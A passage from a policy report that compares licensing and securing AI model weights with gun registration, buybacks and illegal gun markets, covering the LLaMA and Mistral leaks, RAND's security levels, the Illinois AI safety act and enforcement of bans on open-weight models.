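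Within another week a programmer, Georgi Gerganov, had released software that ran the smallest LLaMA on an ordinary laptop, and people who had never applied to Meta were using it. In June Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, who later sponsored the 2025 bill on testing advanced models, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg criticising how Meta had released the model. In July Meta published the weights of Llama 2, the model's successor, for nearly anyone to download. By then Meta had received more than 100,000 requests for the first version.

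The leak required very little misconduct. Meta gave no figure for how many people it approved that week, but if it had approved 1,000 and only one in 300 was willing to share the files, the chance of a leak would have been about 96%. The form could not have identified the leaker, who was probably an ordinary researcher with a low opinion of access restrictions.

The LLaMA leak is better evidence about whether holders can keep weights secure than about how dangerous a leak is. LLaMA was a weak model by the standards of 2026, no serious attack is known to have depended on it, and many researchers were glad of the leak. But the weights leaked after a week even though Meta had chosen who received them, and people would have had stronger reasons to steal a more dangerous model.

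### Mistral, 2024

The French company Mistral AI had far fewer holders to worry about. In late January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, and people who tried it noticed that its answers closely resembled those of Mistral's closed model. On 31 January Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed, watermarked version of an old model.

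Such a mark lets the maker trace a leaked file to the customer who received it, which can deter employees who know about it. But Mistral couldn't use it to get the model back. Mensch didn't demand that the user take the file down, and suggested with some humour that they credit Mistral.

The leaker worked for a customer, not for Mistral, which complicates licensing. A company that gives weights to a business relies on that business's staff, laptops and contractors to keep them secure, and the customer has less to lose than the maker if the model leaks. Both leaks came from people who had permission to have the files or work with them, so neither required hacking.

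### Five levels of protection

The 2024 RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues, is the most detailed attempt to say how secure weights should be. It lists 38 ways an attacker could get at weights, from bribing an employee to tampering with hardware before delivery, and defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should usually stop.

| Level | Should usually stop | Rough resources of that attacker |
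|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, a few weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | About ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | About 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

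A bolted gun cabinet belongs at roughly the first level. The higher levels require measures that have no counterpart in gun law, because a gun can stay locked up when nobody is using it, while the weights of a busy model have to be in the memory of many machines all day. Nevo and colleagues recommend limiting the number of systems that hold the weights, reducing the number of people who can access them, and using chips that keep data encrypted during computation. They judged SL5 impossible at the time and thought companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it.

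Limiting how fast data can leave is one of the more practical defences. If the machines that hold the 810-gigabyte file of Llama 3.1 405B can send out only one megabyte per second, a thief needs more than nine days to copy it instead of two hours, which gives the company time to notice. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size first would cut that to a little over two days. The limit doesn't stop someone from carrying out a copy on a drive, and a customer running the model in its own office would have to set up the same limit itself.

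The companies' statements put them around the middle of this scale. In May 2025 Anthropic said its stronger protections for the weights of Claude Opus 4, including limits on outgoing data, should stop most criminal groups. It did not claim they would stop states or sophisticated insiders. Google DeepMind's safety framework of the same year used RAND's scale and recommended SL2 for models that could give substantial help with a mass-casualty weapon, with higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it cited RAND's view of SL5 as an example of a safeguard that no company could promise alone.

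These companies have the largest security budgets and the most to lose. A hospital or university laboratory with a possession licence would probably struggle to reach SL2. Requiring SL3 of every holder would reduce the number of holders more than any test of need.

No AI company appears to have reported in 2025 or 2026 that outsiders had stolen the weights of a leading closed model. In the nearest confirmed case, a jury in January 2026 convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. Over about a year, he had pasted the material into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. That method would not work for a file of several hundred gigabytes, so the size of large models gives them some protection from theft by company staff.

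The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 could have been worse, since companies store private models there as well as public ones. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) describes the break-in but mentions no theft of weights.

This quiet record is only mildly reassuring. A company may never notice that its weights were copied, and a foreign intelligence service that had a copy would have good reason to keep it secret. A company that did notice would usually have no legal duty to tell the public.

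### The Illinois act

A few American states have begun to regulate how developers protect weights. In July 2026 Illinois became the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, over strong opposition from the Trump administration (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties fall on developers whose yearly revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

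The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its requirements on weights start a year later. From 2027, large developers must file a yearly statement saying who they are and who owns them, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). From 1 January 2028, they must also publish and follow a safety framework that describes their "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against theft or tampering by insiders or outsiders. An independent auditor must check every year that they comply. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is at most 0.6% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered.

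The Illinois act leaves each company to describe its own security and sets no minimum level of protection, whereas Australia specifies what a gun safe must be made of and when it must be bolted down. The Illinois approach has an advantage, because a statute that required today's best practice would be out of date within a year or two. But a company with modest security can comply by describing it honestly. An authority could avoid both problems by requiring one of RAND's security levels and letting the company choose how to meet it.

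The audit rules are better designed than the rules that let Australian gun clubs profit from certifying their own members' need for a gun. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer cannot tie the auditor's fee to the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired the next year has some reason to be lenient.

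The reporting rule for AI developers is much weaker than the one for gun dealers. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 72 hours, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. A gun dealer must report a missing pistol within 48 hours of discovering the loss, whether or not anyone has fired the gun. A developer that discovers its weights have been copied can keep quiet until someone is hurt, and by then the copies may have spread widely. Developers should have to report any theft or suspected theft of weights at once, at least in confidence, because early warning would give hospitals, power companies and other likely targets a little time to prepare.

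The act would not have covered either of the known leaks. Training the largest LLaMA took roughly 5 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold, and the model behind "miqu" was similar in size. The act also puts its duties on the company that trains a model, so a customer with a copy on its own servers, like the one whose employee leaked Mistral's model, would have no duties under it.

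## Will people register or surrender what they already have?

Storage rules and audits protect only the copies an authority knows about. When a government starts licensing something people already own, the owners first have to come forward, and many don't.

### A known count and a guessed total

A compliance rate is the number of guns that owners registered divided by the number they should have registered, which officials have to guess.

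After a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook school in December 2012, Connecticut banned the sale of many more military-style rifles and gave people who already owned one until the end of 2013 to register it. *Tens Of Thousands Flout Gun Registration Law, Risk Becoming Felons* (Haar, 2014) reports that the state police received 47,916 applications, and that about 2,100 incomplete ones could still have counted. A total of 50,000 registrations would be 14% of the rifles if the state had 350,000, the highest figure in Newser's *Why Conn. Assault Weapon Owners May Now Be Felons*, or 50% if it had 100,000. Mike Lawlor, a senior state official, told Connecticut Public that the state knew no more about how many guns were unregistered than about how many residents had illegal drugs.

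Estimates of how many guns a ban covers can differ widely. In May 2020 Canada banned almost 2,000 models of what it calls assault-style firearms. The Government of Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2024) put the number of these guns at about 150,000. Of these, 110,292 came from a register, because the law already required owners to register guns of that class. For the rest, officials took records from 2012 and added 25% for growth in the market. The industry association asked importers how many they had brought in and arrived at 518,000. Giswold and Stanton (2021), working for Parliament's budget officer, could not reconcile the two figures in *Cost Estimate of the Firearm Buy-Back Program*. An import count is probably too high, since owners later export or scrap some guns. The government's figure was probably too low, because it assumed that businesses held about 9,000 of the banned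 guns, and they later handed in more than 12,000.

New York also required registration after Sandy Hook. Its police released the results only after two years of litigation, according to Hudson Valley One's *Massive noncompliance with SAFE Act* (2016). They showed that 23,847 people had registered 44,485 guns. The Trace's *Why the Low Turnout for New York's Assault Weapons Registry* (2015) compares this with an estimate of up to one million guns from the NSSF, an industry group. If there were one million, about 4% were registered. The NSSF opposed the law and benefited from a high total, since the Supreme Court protects weapons "in common use".

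Illinois required owners of banned guns to file a declaration by 1 January 2024. The gun group ISRA's *Thursday Bulletin* (2024) reported that only 1.2% of the state's 2.4 million gun-card holders, about 29,000 people, had done so. This is the figure most often quoted from Illinois, but it isn't a compliance rate, because most card holders never owned a banned gun. If one in ten owned one, the compliance rate was 12%, and if one in 50 did, it was 60%.

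When police in Illinois look up someone's firearm owner's ID card, they now see a "Y" or an "N" for whether the person has declared any banned guns, according to Illinois State Police's *PICA Affidavit Endorsement Added to FOID Status Response* (2023). A "Y" is useful to an officer, but an "N" could mean either that the person has no banned guns or that he has some and didn't declare them.

### Canada's billion-dollar register

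Canada's Firearms Act of 1995 required every gun owner to get a licence by the start of 2001 and to register every gun by the start of 2003. The Department of Justice expected to spend C$119 million over five years and recover C$117 million in fees, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Department of Justice — Costs of Implementing the Canadian Firearms Program* (2002). That would have left taxpayers to pay about C$2 million, but by March 2005 they had paid C$946 million.

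Five provinces refused to run the scheme, so the federal government had to set up its own offices there. The regulations came late, and the government gave up much of the expected income by cutting and refunding fees. In 2004 it dropped the fees for registering guns, partly to encourage compliance. The computer system was another large expense. *Canadian Firearms Program* (Office of the Auditor General of Canada, 2006) reports that work on a replacement began before the new rules were in place, and that its expected cost rose to at least C$90 million.

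This includes the cost of licensing and screening owners, so it is a little unfair to call it the cost of the gun register, as critics often do. From 2004 the government capped spending on registration itself at C$25 million a year, less than a third of the programme's annual budget.

The money did bring in a lot of registrations. By February 2003, more than 1.9 million owners had licences and had registered over 6 million guns, a minister told the House of Commons (openparliament.ca). That is about three-quarters of the 2.46 million owners and 7.9 million guns the government had estimated.

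The 2006 audit found that the agency in charge had never assessed the quality of its records and didn't know how many entries were incomplete. By 2010, police systems were searching the register more than 14,000 times a day, but many of these searches ran automatically whenever an officer looked up a name or address, so the figure doesn't show how often the results helped. An officer also couldn't treat a blank result as proof that a house had no guns.

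In April 2012 Canada's Conservative government under Stephen Harper ended registration for ordinary rifles and shotguns and ordered officials to destroy the records. Quebec sued to keep its share of the records, lost in the Supreme Court in 2015, and built its own register. Because of the repeal, the federal government had to guess part of the total number of guns affected when it banned some guns in 2020.

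### The Canadian count of 2026

Canada banned further models in 2024 and 2025, and then offered to pay individual owners who declared their banned guns between 19 January and 31 March 2026. By the deadline, 37,869 owners had declared more than 67,000 guns, according to the Government of Canada's *Declaration period for the Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program closing* (2026), and late cases took the total above 68,000. Officials had planned for 136,000 (Taylor, *67,000 firearms declared under Liberals' 'buy back' program*, 2026). Even if the 110,292 banned guns on the register were the only ones in Canada, owners would have declared only about 62% of them.

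The number of guns declared overstates the number surrendered. Alberta and Saskatchewan have passed laws that obstruct the scheme, leaving about 8,600 declared guns uncollected there, according to the gun-control group PolySeSouvient (2026). Excluding these, the government can have collected at most about 59,000 guns, or 44% of the planned number. The scheme ended in October, and by November the government had not published how many guns it had collected.

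Businesses came forward more readily. They had already handed in 12,000 guns, and they claimed payment for more than 61,900 others in a second round covering all three bans, according to the Government of Canada's *Firearms compensation program for businesses closes* (2026). A shop can't legally sell the banned stock and keeps records that an inspector can read, so it has little reason to keep the guns.

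| Case | Came forward | Estimated total | Who made the estimate | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, owners licensed by 2003 | 1.9 million | 2.46 million | Government | 77% |
| Canada, guns registered by 2003 | 6 million | 7.9 million | Government | 76% |
| Canada, guns declared by individuals, 2026 | 68,000 | 136,000 (planned for) | Government | 50% |
| The same guns | 68,000 | 518,000 (2020 ban only, with dealers' stock) | Gun industry | 13% |
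| Connecticut, 2013 | 50,000 | 100,000 to 350,000 | Various | 14–50% |
| New Zealand buyback, 2019 | 61,332 | 175,000 | A critic of buybacks | 35% |
| West Germany, registration of 1972 | 3.2 million | 17 to 20 million | Unofficial | 16–19% |
| New York, by 2015 | 44,485 | up to 1 million | Gun industry | 4% or more |

The highest rates are based on government totals, and the lowest on totals from the industry or critics. Each side has a reason to guess in its own favour, so the true rate in most of these cases is probably between the two. Writers on gun policy often repeat the old West German figure, which depends on a guess about how many guns had survived the war.

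The New Zealand total comes from the Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank that opposes buybacks. New Zealand's Auditor-General concluded that nobody could work out what share of the banned guns owners had handed in, because nobody knew how many the country had. Australia also has no firm total to compare with the 650,000 guns that owners handed in during its 1996 buyback, because three states, including New South Wales, had not registered ordinary rifles and shotguns before then.

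### Refusing, not knowing and waiting

Joseph Fuller of Cohoes, New York, told a reporter that he owned at least one gun he should have registered and saw no need to register it. His friends had advised him not to worry about it, according to GBH's *Flouting the Law, Some New Yorkers Won't Register Guns* (2015). In Connecticut, the head of a gun group said that many owners simply didn't know about the law. Both kinds of owner would appear in the statistics as having failed to register, but a reminder would help only with those who didn't know about the law.

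A government can write to every owner and then reopen registration for a month to find out whether people had failed to register because they didn't know they had to. Canada came close to this when it set out to notify every licence holder about its payment scheme (Government of Canada, 2026). Not knowing about the scheme therefore probably explains little of the shortfall, although some owners may not have realised that their gun was among the more than 2,500 banned models.

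Some Canadians refused openly. In *WITHDRAW from the ASFCP*, Wilson (2026) urged owners who had already declared their guns to withdraw their declarations. Others may just be waiting for the Supreme Court, which has agreed to hear a challenge to the 2020 ban. The government has extended its amnesty until 90 days after the ruling, which it expects in 2027. An owner who waits gives up the payment but risks no prosecution in the meantime, and may be able to keep the gun if the challenge succeeds.

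People may forget that a model they downloaded two years ago is still on an old drive, or may not know that an application on their laptop came with model weights. A law on weights would lead to far more unintentional non-compliance than a law on rifles, and the penalties should allow for it.

### What brings owners forward

Payment helps, but when Canada offered it, individual owners declared only half the guns the government had planned for. Running a buyback also costs money beyond the payments to owners. New Zealand expected to spend NZ$18 million on running its buyback and later put the figure at about NZ$35 million, on top of roughly NZ$120 million in compensation.

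People also put off filing until the last moment. In Illinois only 2,430 people had filed by early November 2023, according to Buckley Fine Law's *Illinois Assault Weapons Registration Requirement*, and about twelve times as many had filed by the deadline eight weeks later. Canada's declarations rose from 51,000 to 67,000 around the final week. A deadline stops prompting people to file if the government keeps postponing it, and Canada has now extended its amnesty four times.

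A licence that owners want to keep gives them a stronger motive than either. In Canada a person needs a licence to buy ammunition, and an owner who keeps a banned gun after the amnesty can lose the licence and with it the right to own other guns. The prospect of resale can also motivate owners to register. Under the 1995 law a Canadian who sold a gun needed official approval for the transfer, and the buyer got a new registration certificate, so an unregistered gun was hard to sell lawfully. New Zealand's newest register, which opened in June 2023, also ties registration to sales and licences. Owners have to enter their guns when they buy or sell one or renew their licence, and everyone else has until the end of August 2028.

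People may also refuse to register because they don't trust the government with the list. American gun groups warn that registration leads to confiscation, and Canada's experience gives them some support. Many of the guns it banned in 2020 were registered, which made their owners the easiest to find. A government that wants people to register model weights could promise in the statute never to use the list for a ban, but a later legislature could repeal the promise.

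New South Wales is now running a buyback with most of these advantages. Its register shows who owns more guns than the new limit of four. Before the scheme opened, The Queenslander's *Buyback bookings* (2026) reported that owners could return hundreds of thousands of guns. In the first month they surrendered 1,949 and applied to hand in another 8,946, according to Xinhua's *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (2026). That is a slow start, but many owners have a good reason to wait, because payments are capped at A$1,000 a gun until early 2027, when they will rise to as much as A$10,000 for expensive guns.

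### A revoked licence and a gun nobody collected

In January 2014 Gary Martin of Aurora, Illinois, got a state gun card and used it to buy a handgun that March. The background check had missed his 1995 conviction in Mississippi for aggravated assault. When he applied for a permit to carry the gun, police took his fingerprints and found the conviction. They revoked his card and wrote telling him to give up the gun, but nobody went to collect it. In February 2019 he used the gun to kill five people at the company that had just dismissed him.

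Illinois relied on people who lost their cards to confirm in writing what they had done with their guns, and most never sent the form. Canada had a similar weakness. The 2006 audit found that the agency had no formal process for following up revocations with the police, so it couldn't tell Parliament what the revocations had achieved.

California goes further and keeps a list of people who appear to own a gun and are no longer allowed to. It automatically compares records of gun sales with new convictions, restraining orders and some mental health records. The list held more than 20,000 names for much of the early 2020s, even though state agents cleared thousands of cases a year, because about as many new names were added. A person's presence on the list doesn't entitle agents to search their home, so agents often depend on the person's consent. They can look only for guns that somebody recorded,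 so the list would be impossible without a register.

A licensing authority for weights could keep a similar list, which would be short if there were only a few hundred licensed organisations. Agents could act within a day of a revocation, but they couldn't be sure they had seized every copy.

### How many copies are already out there?

Open-weight models have no import records, and the closest thing to a sales figure is the download count on sites such as Hugging Face. In March 2025 Meta announced that its Llama models had passed a billion downloads, but fewer than a billion people have Llama. Hugging Face's counter goes up whenever a program requests certain of a model's files, so a company whose servers fetch a fresh copy each time they start can add thousands of downloads. The count also leaves out copies that people pass to each other, and modified versions under other names are counted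 separately.

The table works through an invented model with 10 million recorded downloads, under two sets of assumptions that are both defensible.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads per holder | 200 | 5 |
| Holders who have ever downloaded it | 50,000 | 2 million |
| Share who still have a copy | 10% | 50% |
| Holders now, from this site | 5,000 | 1 million |
| Holders now, with copies from elsewhere | 5,500 | 2 million |

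If 5,000 people applied for a licence, the compliance rate would be 91% on the low estimate and 0.25% on the high one. These two estimates differ by a factor of more than 300, compared with about three and a half for the two Canadian estimates. A better estimate would need the site's private logs. The authority could also write to people who had to give a developer their name and email address before downloading, as Meta required for many Llama models, much as Canada wrote to its licence holders.

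### Surrendering a file

If half the gun owners in a city surrender their guns and the police destroy them, thieves have about half as many guns to steal. If half the holders of a set of weights delete their copies, the model is nearly as easy to get as before. Partial compliance can at most keep the model away from people who wouldn't bother to look for it.

Paying people to delete their copies would also be a mistake. A holder could copy the file first and sell the government the original, or make a thousand copies and claim payment for each. Even if each person could claim only once, people who had never wanted the model would be tempted to download it for the money.

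Cryptographers have a partial solution to the problem of proving that weights were deleted. An inspector sends a computer enough random data to fill its memory and storage, then reveals a secret key and asks for a short code calculated from the key and all the data. A computer that had kept 810 gigabytes of weights would have no room for 810 gigabytes of the random data, so it would almost certainly get the code wrong. The method works only if the inspector knows exactly how much storage the computer has and can cut it off from every other computer. Even then, it can't rule out a copy on a separate drive.

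An authority would mostly have to rely on signed statements, as companies already do when a contract requires them to delete a customer's data. A false statement could be a crime, and an employee might report it. These risks would help deter a hospital or a bank, which has lawyers and a reputation to protect, and the way Canadian businesses came forward suggests that organisations would mostly obey. A hobbyist with an encrypted drive would face almost no risk of being caught.

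### Old models and new ones

Connecticut let existing owners keep their rifles, an arrangement known as grandfathering. A registered rifle can go only to a licensed dealer or an heir, according to Giffords' *Registration of Firearms in Connecticut*. Lawlor told Connecticut Public (2014) that the aim was to have fewer of these weapons in circulation over time, and that a complete register had never been the goal. He also said the state would not go looking for people who had failed to register.

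A legislature that grandfathered published weights in the same way would register current holders and forbid them to pass copies on. Registration would miss most holders, for the reasons above, and the ban would be nearly impossible to enforce against them. The number of copies wouldn't fall through wear either, since a file can last indefinitely.

The alternative is to leave published models alone and license only new ones, so that people who already have a model don't become criminals by doing nothing. The authority then starts with a complete list of who has copies, because at first only the developer has any. This also avoids a rush to get copies before the rules take effect. Americans buy more guns when a ban looks likely, and a grace period for a model that anyone can download would encourage people to save copies.

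A law that treats existing models differently from new ones would have to say when a modified model counts as new, because people keep improving old models with further training. It could require a licence once a modified model passes the ability threshold that applies to new ones. That would be hard to check on a private machine but easier when somebody publishes the modified model.

The more serious weakness is that old models keep their abilities, even though they lose much of their commercial value when better ones appear. A model that can help someone design a pathogen today will still be able to in ten years, on cheaper hardware. Exempting published models does little harm if only their successors can do this. But if a published model already can, licensing the next one will mostly burden people who obey the law, because anyone planning an attack can use the exempt one.

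## What do black markets and lax neighbours do to a licensing system?

Registers and buybacks reach people who got their guns lawfully. Most people who commit crimes with guns got them unlawfully, so the value of licensing also depends on how hard that is.

### Where criminals get guns

In 2016 interviewers questioned 24,848 people in American state and federal prisons. *Source and Use of Firearms Involved in Crimes* (Alper and Glaze, 2019) reports that 21% had a gun with them during the crime that put them in prison. Of those who said where it came from, 43% got it on the street or from another illegal seller, and 25% got it from a relative or friend who sold, lent or gave it to them. Another 6% stole it. Only 10% got it from a shop, pawnbroker, flea market or gun show, and 7% bought it from a licensed dealer under their own name.

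Prisoners may lie, and three in ten of those selected didn't take part. Their answers also cover only how they got the gun themselves, and many of the "street" guns may have been stolen from lawful owners. Roughly one in seven of the armed prisoners serving time for homicide got the gun from a retail source, compared with about one in 24 of those serving time for robbery. A check at the point of sale therefore covers a larger share of people who will kill than of people who will rob, though only a minority of either.

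When police recover a gun, ATF can use its serial number to trace it from the maker to the dealer, whose records name the first buyer. ATF's *Protecting America from Trafficked Firearms* describes traces of more than 1.9 million guns that police recovered between 2017 and 2021. ATF identified the first buyer in 77% of cases, and many of the guns had since passed to somebody else. For pistols, the median time from the shop sale to recovery was 2.9 years. The trace usually stops at the first buyer because federal law doesn't require private sellers to keep records. Police also choose which guns to trace, so the sample isn't random.

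A lawful gun can reach a barred person in several ways. A straw buyer can pass the dealer's check and buy it for him. An owner can sell it to him without a record after they meet online or at a gun show. Federal law forbids an owner to sell to a person he knows is barred, but it doesn't require him to ask whether a buyer is barred. Thieves also supply some barred people. Some owners pass every check and commit their first crime later, with their own gun.

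ATF surveyed its agents about 9,708 closed trafficking investigations. According to the gun-control group Everytown (2024), 40.7% involved unlicensed dealing, 39.5% straw purchases and 17.3% thefts from dealers. Cases against corrupt licensed dealers became less common, while home-made guns joined the ten most frequent sources. These shares probably overstate the routes that leave paperwork, because agents can only investigate what they notice, and a pistol lent between relatives rarely leads to a federal case.

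### How badly an illegal gun market can work

*Underground Gun Markets* (Cook, Ludwig and colleagues, 2007) found that buying a gun illegally in Chicago was quite different from ordering fries and a Coke at a drive-through, the comparison a gang member there had made in the New York Times in 1992. If buying a gun were typically that easy, a licence would only inconvenience honest people. Co-author Sudhir Venkatesh, a sociologist, interviewed about 500 people in a poor and violent part of the city's South Side, including gang leaders, thieves, gun brokers and young people.

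The young people paid $250 to $400 for cheap pistols of makes that sold legally for $50 to $100. Many buyers went through a broker, who charged $30 to $50, and brokers told Venkatesh that 30 to 40% of their attempted deals fell through. Sometimes the supplier had no gun, sometimes the two sides couldn't agree where to meet, and sometimes the broker suspected the customer was a police officer. Of 17 people who made much of their living from theft, only one expected to find a gun in less than a week. Ammunition was even scarcer. One youth paid $50 for ten bullets, which would have bought 500 in a legal shop.

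Cook and colleagues attribute these difficulties to a market that was both illegal and small. Sellers can't advertise and cheated buyers can't sue, so each side wants to know something about the other before they meet. When more people trade, a buyer is more likely to know a seller, or to know someone who does. The neighbourhood had about 1,400 gun sales a year, compared with at least 200,000 cocaine sales. Cocaine buyers could go to a known street corner, while gun buyers had to ask around. The drug gangs could have sold guns to their existing customers, but police cracked down on any gang whose guns turned up, which threatened its drug income.

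The interviews come from one neighbourhood and weren't a random sample, but a separate survey of people under arrest supports them. Outside Chicago, about 60% of arrestees who had never owned a gun but might want one thought it would take at least a week to get one. The study's age is a better reason for caution. ATF now lists social media and online marketplaces among the places where traffickers sell, so finding a seller may be easier than it was.

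Chicago had banned most handguns since 1982, but Cook and colleagues doubt that the ban caused the scarcity. They estimated gun ownership from the share of suicides committed with guns. After the ban, that share fell by 4.3 percentage points in Cook County, which contains Chicago, and by 8.8 points in the surrounding counties, which had no ban. They attribute the scarcity more to the city's low rate of gun ownership, which predated the ban, and to police who had made a priority of seizing guns. It seems the ban would not have made much difference without both scarce guns and determined policing.

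Gun scarcity seems to affect crime. Across the 200 largest American counties, a one-percentage-point rise in a measure of gun ownership went with a rise of about 0.16 points in the share of homicides committed with guns. Cook and colleagues caution that the link may not be causal, and the corresponding result for robbery was too small to distinguish from chance.

British prices suggest that stricter laws can make guns scarce for criminals. Cook and colleagues cite a Home Office study by Hales and others (2006), who interviewed 80 people imprisoned for gun offences. A new 9 mm pistol typically cost £1,000 to £1,400, while a gun known to have been used in a crime cost £150 to £200. The discount presumably reflects the risk that police will link the new owner to an old shooting. People still bought these used guns, which suggests that British criminals had too few to throw one away after using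 it. Ammunition was harder to get than guns, as in Chicago.

### Guns from the next state

Guns can enter even a strict jurisdiction with good police from other places. Of the guns that police seized and successfully traced in the neighbourhood Venkatesh studied, 46% came from Illinois, 11.5% from Indiana and 10.9% from Mississippi.

Using federal tracing data, the economist Brian Knight found in *State Gun Policy and Cross-State Externalities* (2013) that guns tend to flow from states with weak laws to states with strict ones, and that the flows are larger between nearby states. He also found that criminals were more likely to have guns in states whose neighbours had weak laws. *Firearm laws and illegal firearm flow between US states* (2020) found that adjacent states exchanged about two and a half times as many crime guns as states that don't share a border, and that the flow fell by about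 65% with each extra 1,000 kilometres between states. Vital City's *New York's Iron Pipeline Problem* reports that states along the trafficking route from the south accounted for 40% of crime guns recovered in New York State in 2021.

Weak gun laws in one state undermine strict laws in another, but only partly. A trafficker who buys guns in Georgia to sell in New York has to drive them north and risk arrest on the way, so he charges more for them. Distance protects New York a little, even without border guards, and protects Hawaii much more.

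### The same market for a file

Almost none of these obstacles apply to published model weights. The table compares a pistol in Venkatesh's neighbourhood with model weights that a government bans after their maker has published them.

| Obstacle | Pistol in Chicago | Weights of a published model, after a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Several times the legal price | Nothing, since the giver keeps his own copy |
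| Finding a supplier | Often more than a week | A link, which anyone can repost |
| Danger from the other side | Robbery, or an undercover officer | No meeting, though a file may carry malicious code |
| Checking the goods | Sellers discourage test-firing | The downloader compares the file's digital fingerprint with the one the maker published |
| Effect of each deal on supply | One gun fewer for sale | One more person who can supply it |

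In Chicago's illegal gun market, the small number of traders made every deal harder, whereas a torrent gets easier to use as more people join it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the spread of open weights as quick and hard to track.

A thief who steals a closed model's weights and keeps them secret can charge the first buyer a high price, but that buyer can then undercut him or give the file away. His best customer is therefore someone who wants the model and wants nobody else to have it, such as an intelligence service. So a theft for money may never lead to a public leak, whereas the people who leaked Meta's and Mistral's models gave them away.

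Someone who downloads a model still needs a computer that can run it. For the largest models that computer is expensive, and needing one limits use roughly as needing ammunition did in Chicago.

### Driving a model underground

The AI reporter Tony Peng has argued that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so an American ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers. MacCarthy, who offers the fullest reply, points out that governments outlaw many things that only bad actors go on doing, including copyright infringement and sharing child abuse images. Anyone who wanted a banned model, he says, would have to download it from a site like Hugging Face or run it on computers rented from a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of these. The ban would push the model into the same black market as stolen credit cards and illegal drugs,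 where ordinary companies don't do business. He thinks the real gap in enforcement is offshore companies and customers that American law can't easily reach, and that the remedy is an agreement with other countries, above all China.

This reply claims both that a ban would greatly reduce ordinary use and that it would make a dangerous model hard for bad actors to get. The evidence for the first claim is much better. A bank or a software company has no reason to risk prosecution to save money on a model when legal ones do the same job. Like the Chicago gangs that stayed out of the gun trade, Hugging Face and the cloud companies would endanger a much larger business by supplying one banned product.

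Hosting sites are a practical place to enforce a ban because users need to be able to find models there. Hugging Face held more than two million public models by 2025, but if someone uploads a banned model under its own name, the site can find it with the same search its users would run. If the uploader renames it, the site may miss it, but so will most of the people who wanted it. Matching fingerprints would help less, because changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and people often modify open-weight models in many stages across several countries. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* mentions thousands of text models altered specifically to disable their safeguards. Any order to remove a model would have to cover its altered versions too.

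Washington would probably need a new statute to stop Americans from downloading Chinese models. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout 2026), a post on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, opposes restrictions on open weights. It explains that putting a Chinese company on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, restricts what Americans may send to the company but doesn't stop anyone from downloading its models. The law behind most American sanctions exempts "informational materials", and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Stout would rather make companies that sell hosted access police their customers, because those companies can see accounts, payments and patterns of questions. That is sensible for hosted models, but it doesn't help with models that people run on their own machines.

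### Does a ban push use out of sight?

The opposing case is that restriction makes AI use harder to see without reducing it much. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that when governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, users move to informal channels, foreign cloud companies and suppliers outside Western regulation. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. He also cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited public AI tools.

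Neither example is conclusive. The smuggling case shows that some people evade chip controls, but Gomes doesn't compare the chips that got through with those that didn't. The employees in Gartner's survey broke a workplace rule to use a lawful website that was easy to reach, and they risked a reprimand. A ban that removed the model from every well-known site would be harder to ignore. Chicago's illegal gun market was hidden, but it was also small, slow and expensive, so a market can shrink as it becomes less visible.

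Restriction also reduces oversight less than Gomes suggests, because nobody oversees most use of open weights now, including when a company runs a model on its own machines. A ban would still lose the information that download sites and cloud companies hold about their users. Gomes has a stronger point about supervised alternatives, because a hospital that can get a licence quickly has much less reason to break the law. He would put the controls into the chips that run the models, so that the weights could circulate freely.

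### The attacker who looks for it

MacCarthy's claim about bad actors is weaker. He is wrong that they would have to use a site like Hugging Face, since the LLaMA weights spread by torrent in 2023 even though Meta had never published them. An attacker needs to download the file only once, and could have done so before the ban. His comparison with the criminal underground also weakens his claim because, by his own account, people sell cyberattack tools there, and their customers are the people he wants to stop.

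Even an unsophisticated criminal could find a torrent of such a file. Uren describes Scattered Spider, a loose group of mostly very young hackers whom the US Justice Department links to more than 100 break-ins and over $100 million in ransom payments. Two members whom British courts sentenced in July 2026 were 18 and 20. A common method in their circle was to talk IT help desks into resetting somebody's login.

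A ban would still stop some would-be attackers. Some are lazy, some would give up when a hosted model refused, and some would fear that a download could identify them. Like the effort of applying for a licence, a ban should help more against frequent, small-scale misuse than against an attempt to start an epidemic, for which one persistent person with an old copy of the weights is enough.

### Chinese models as the lax neighbour

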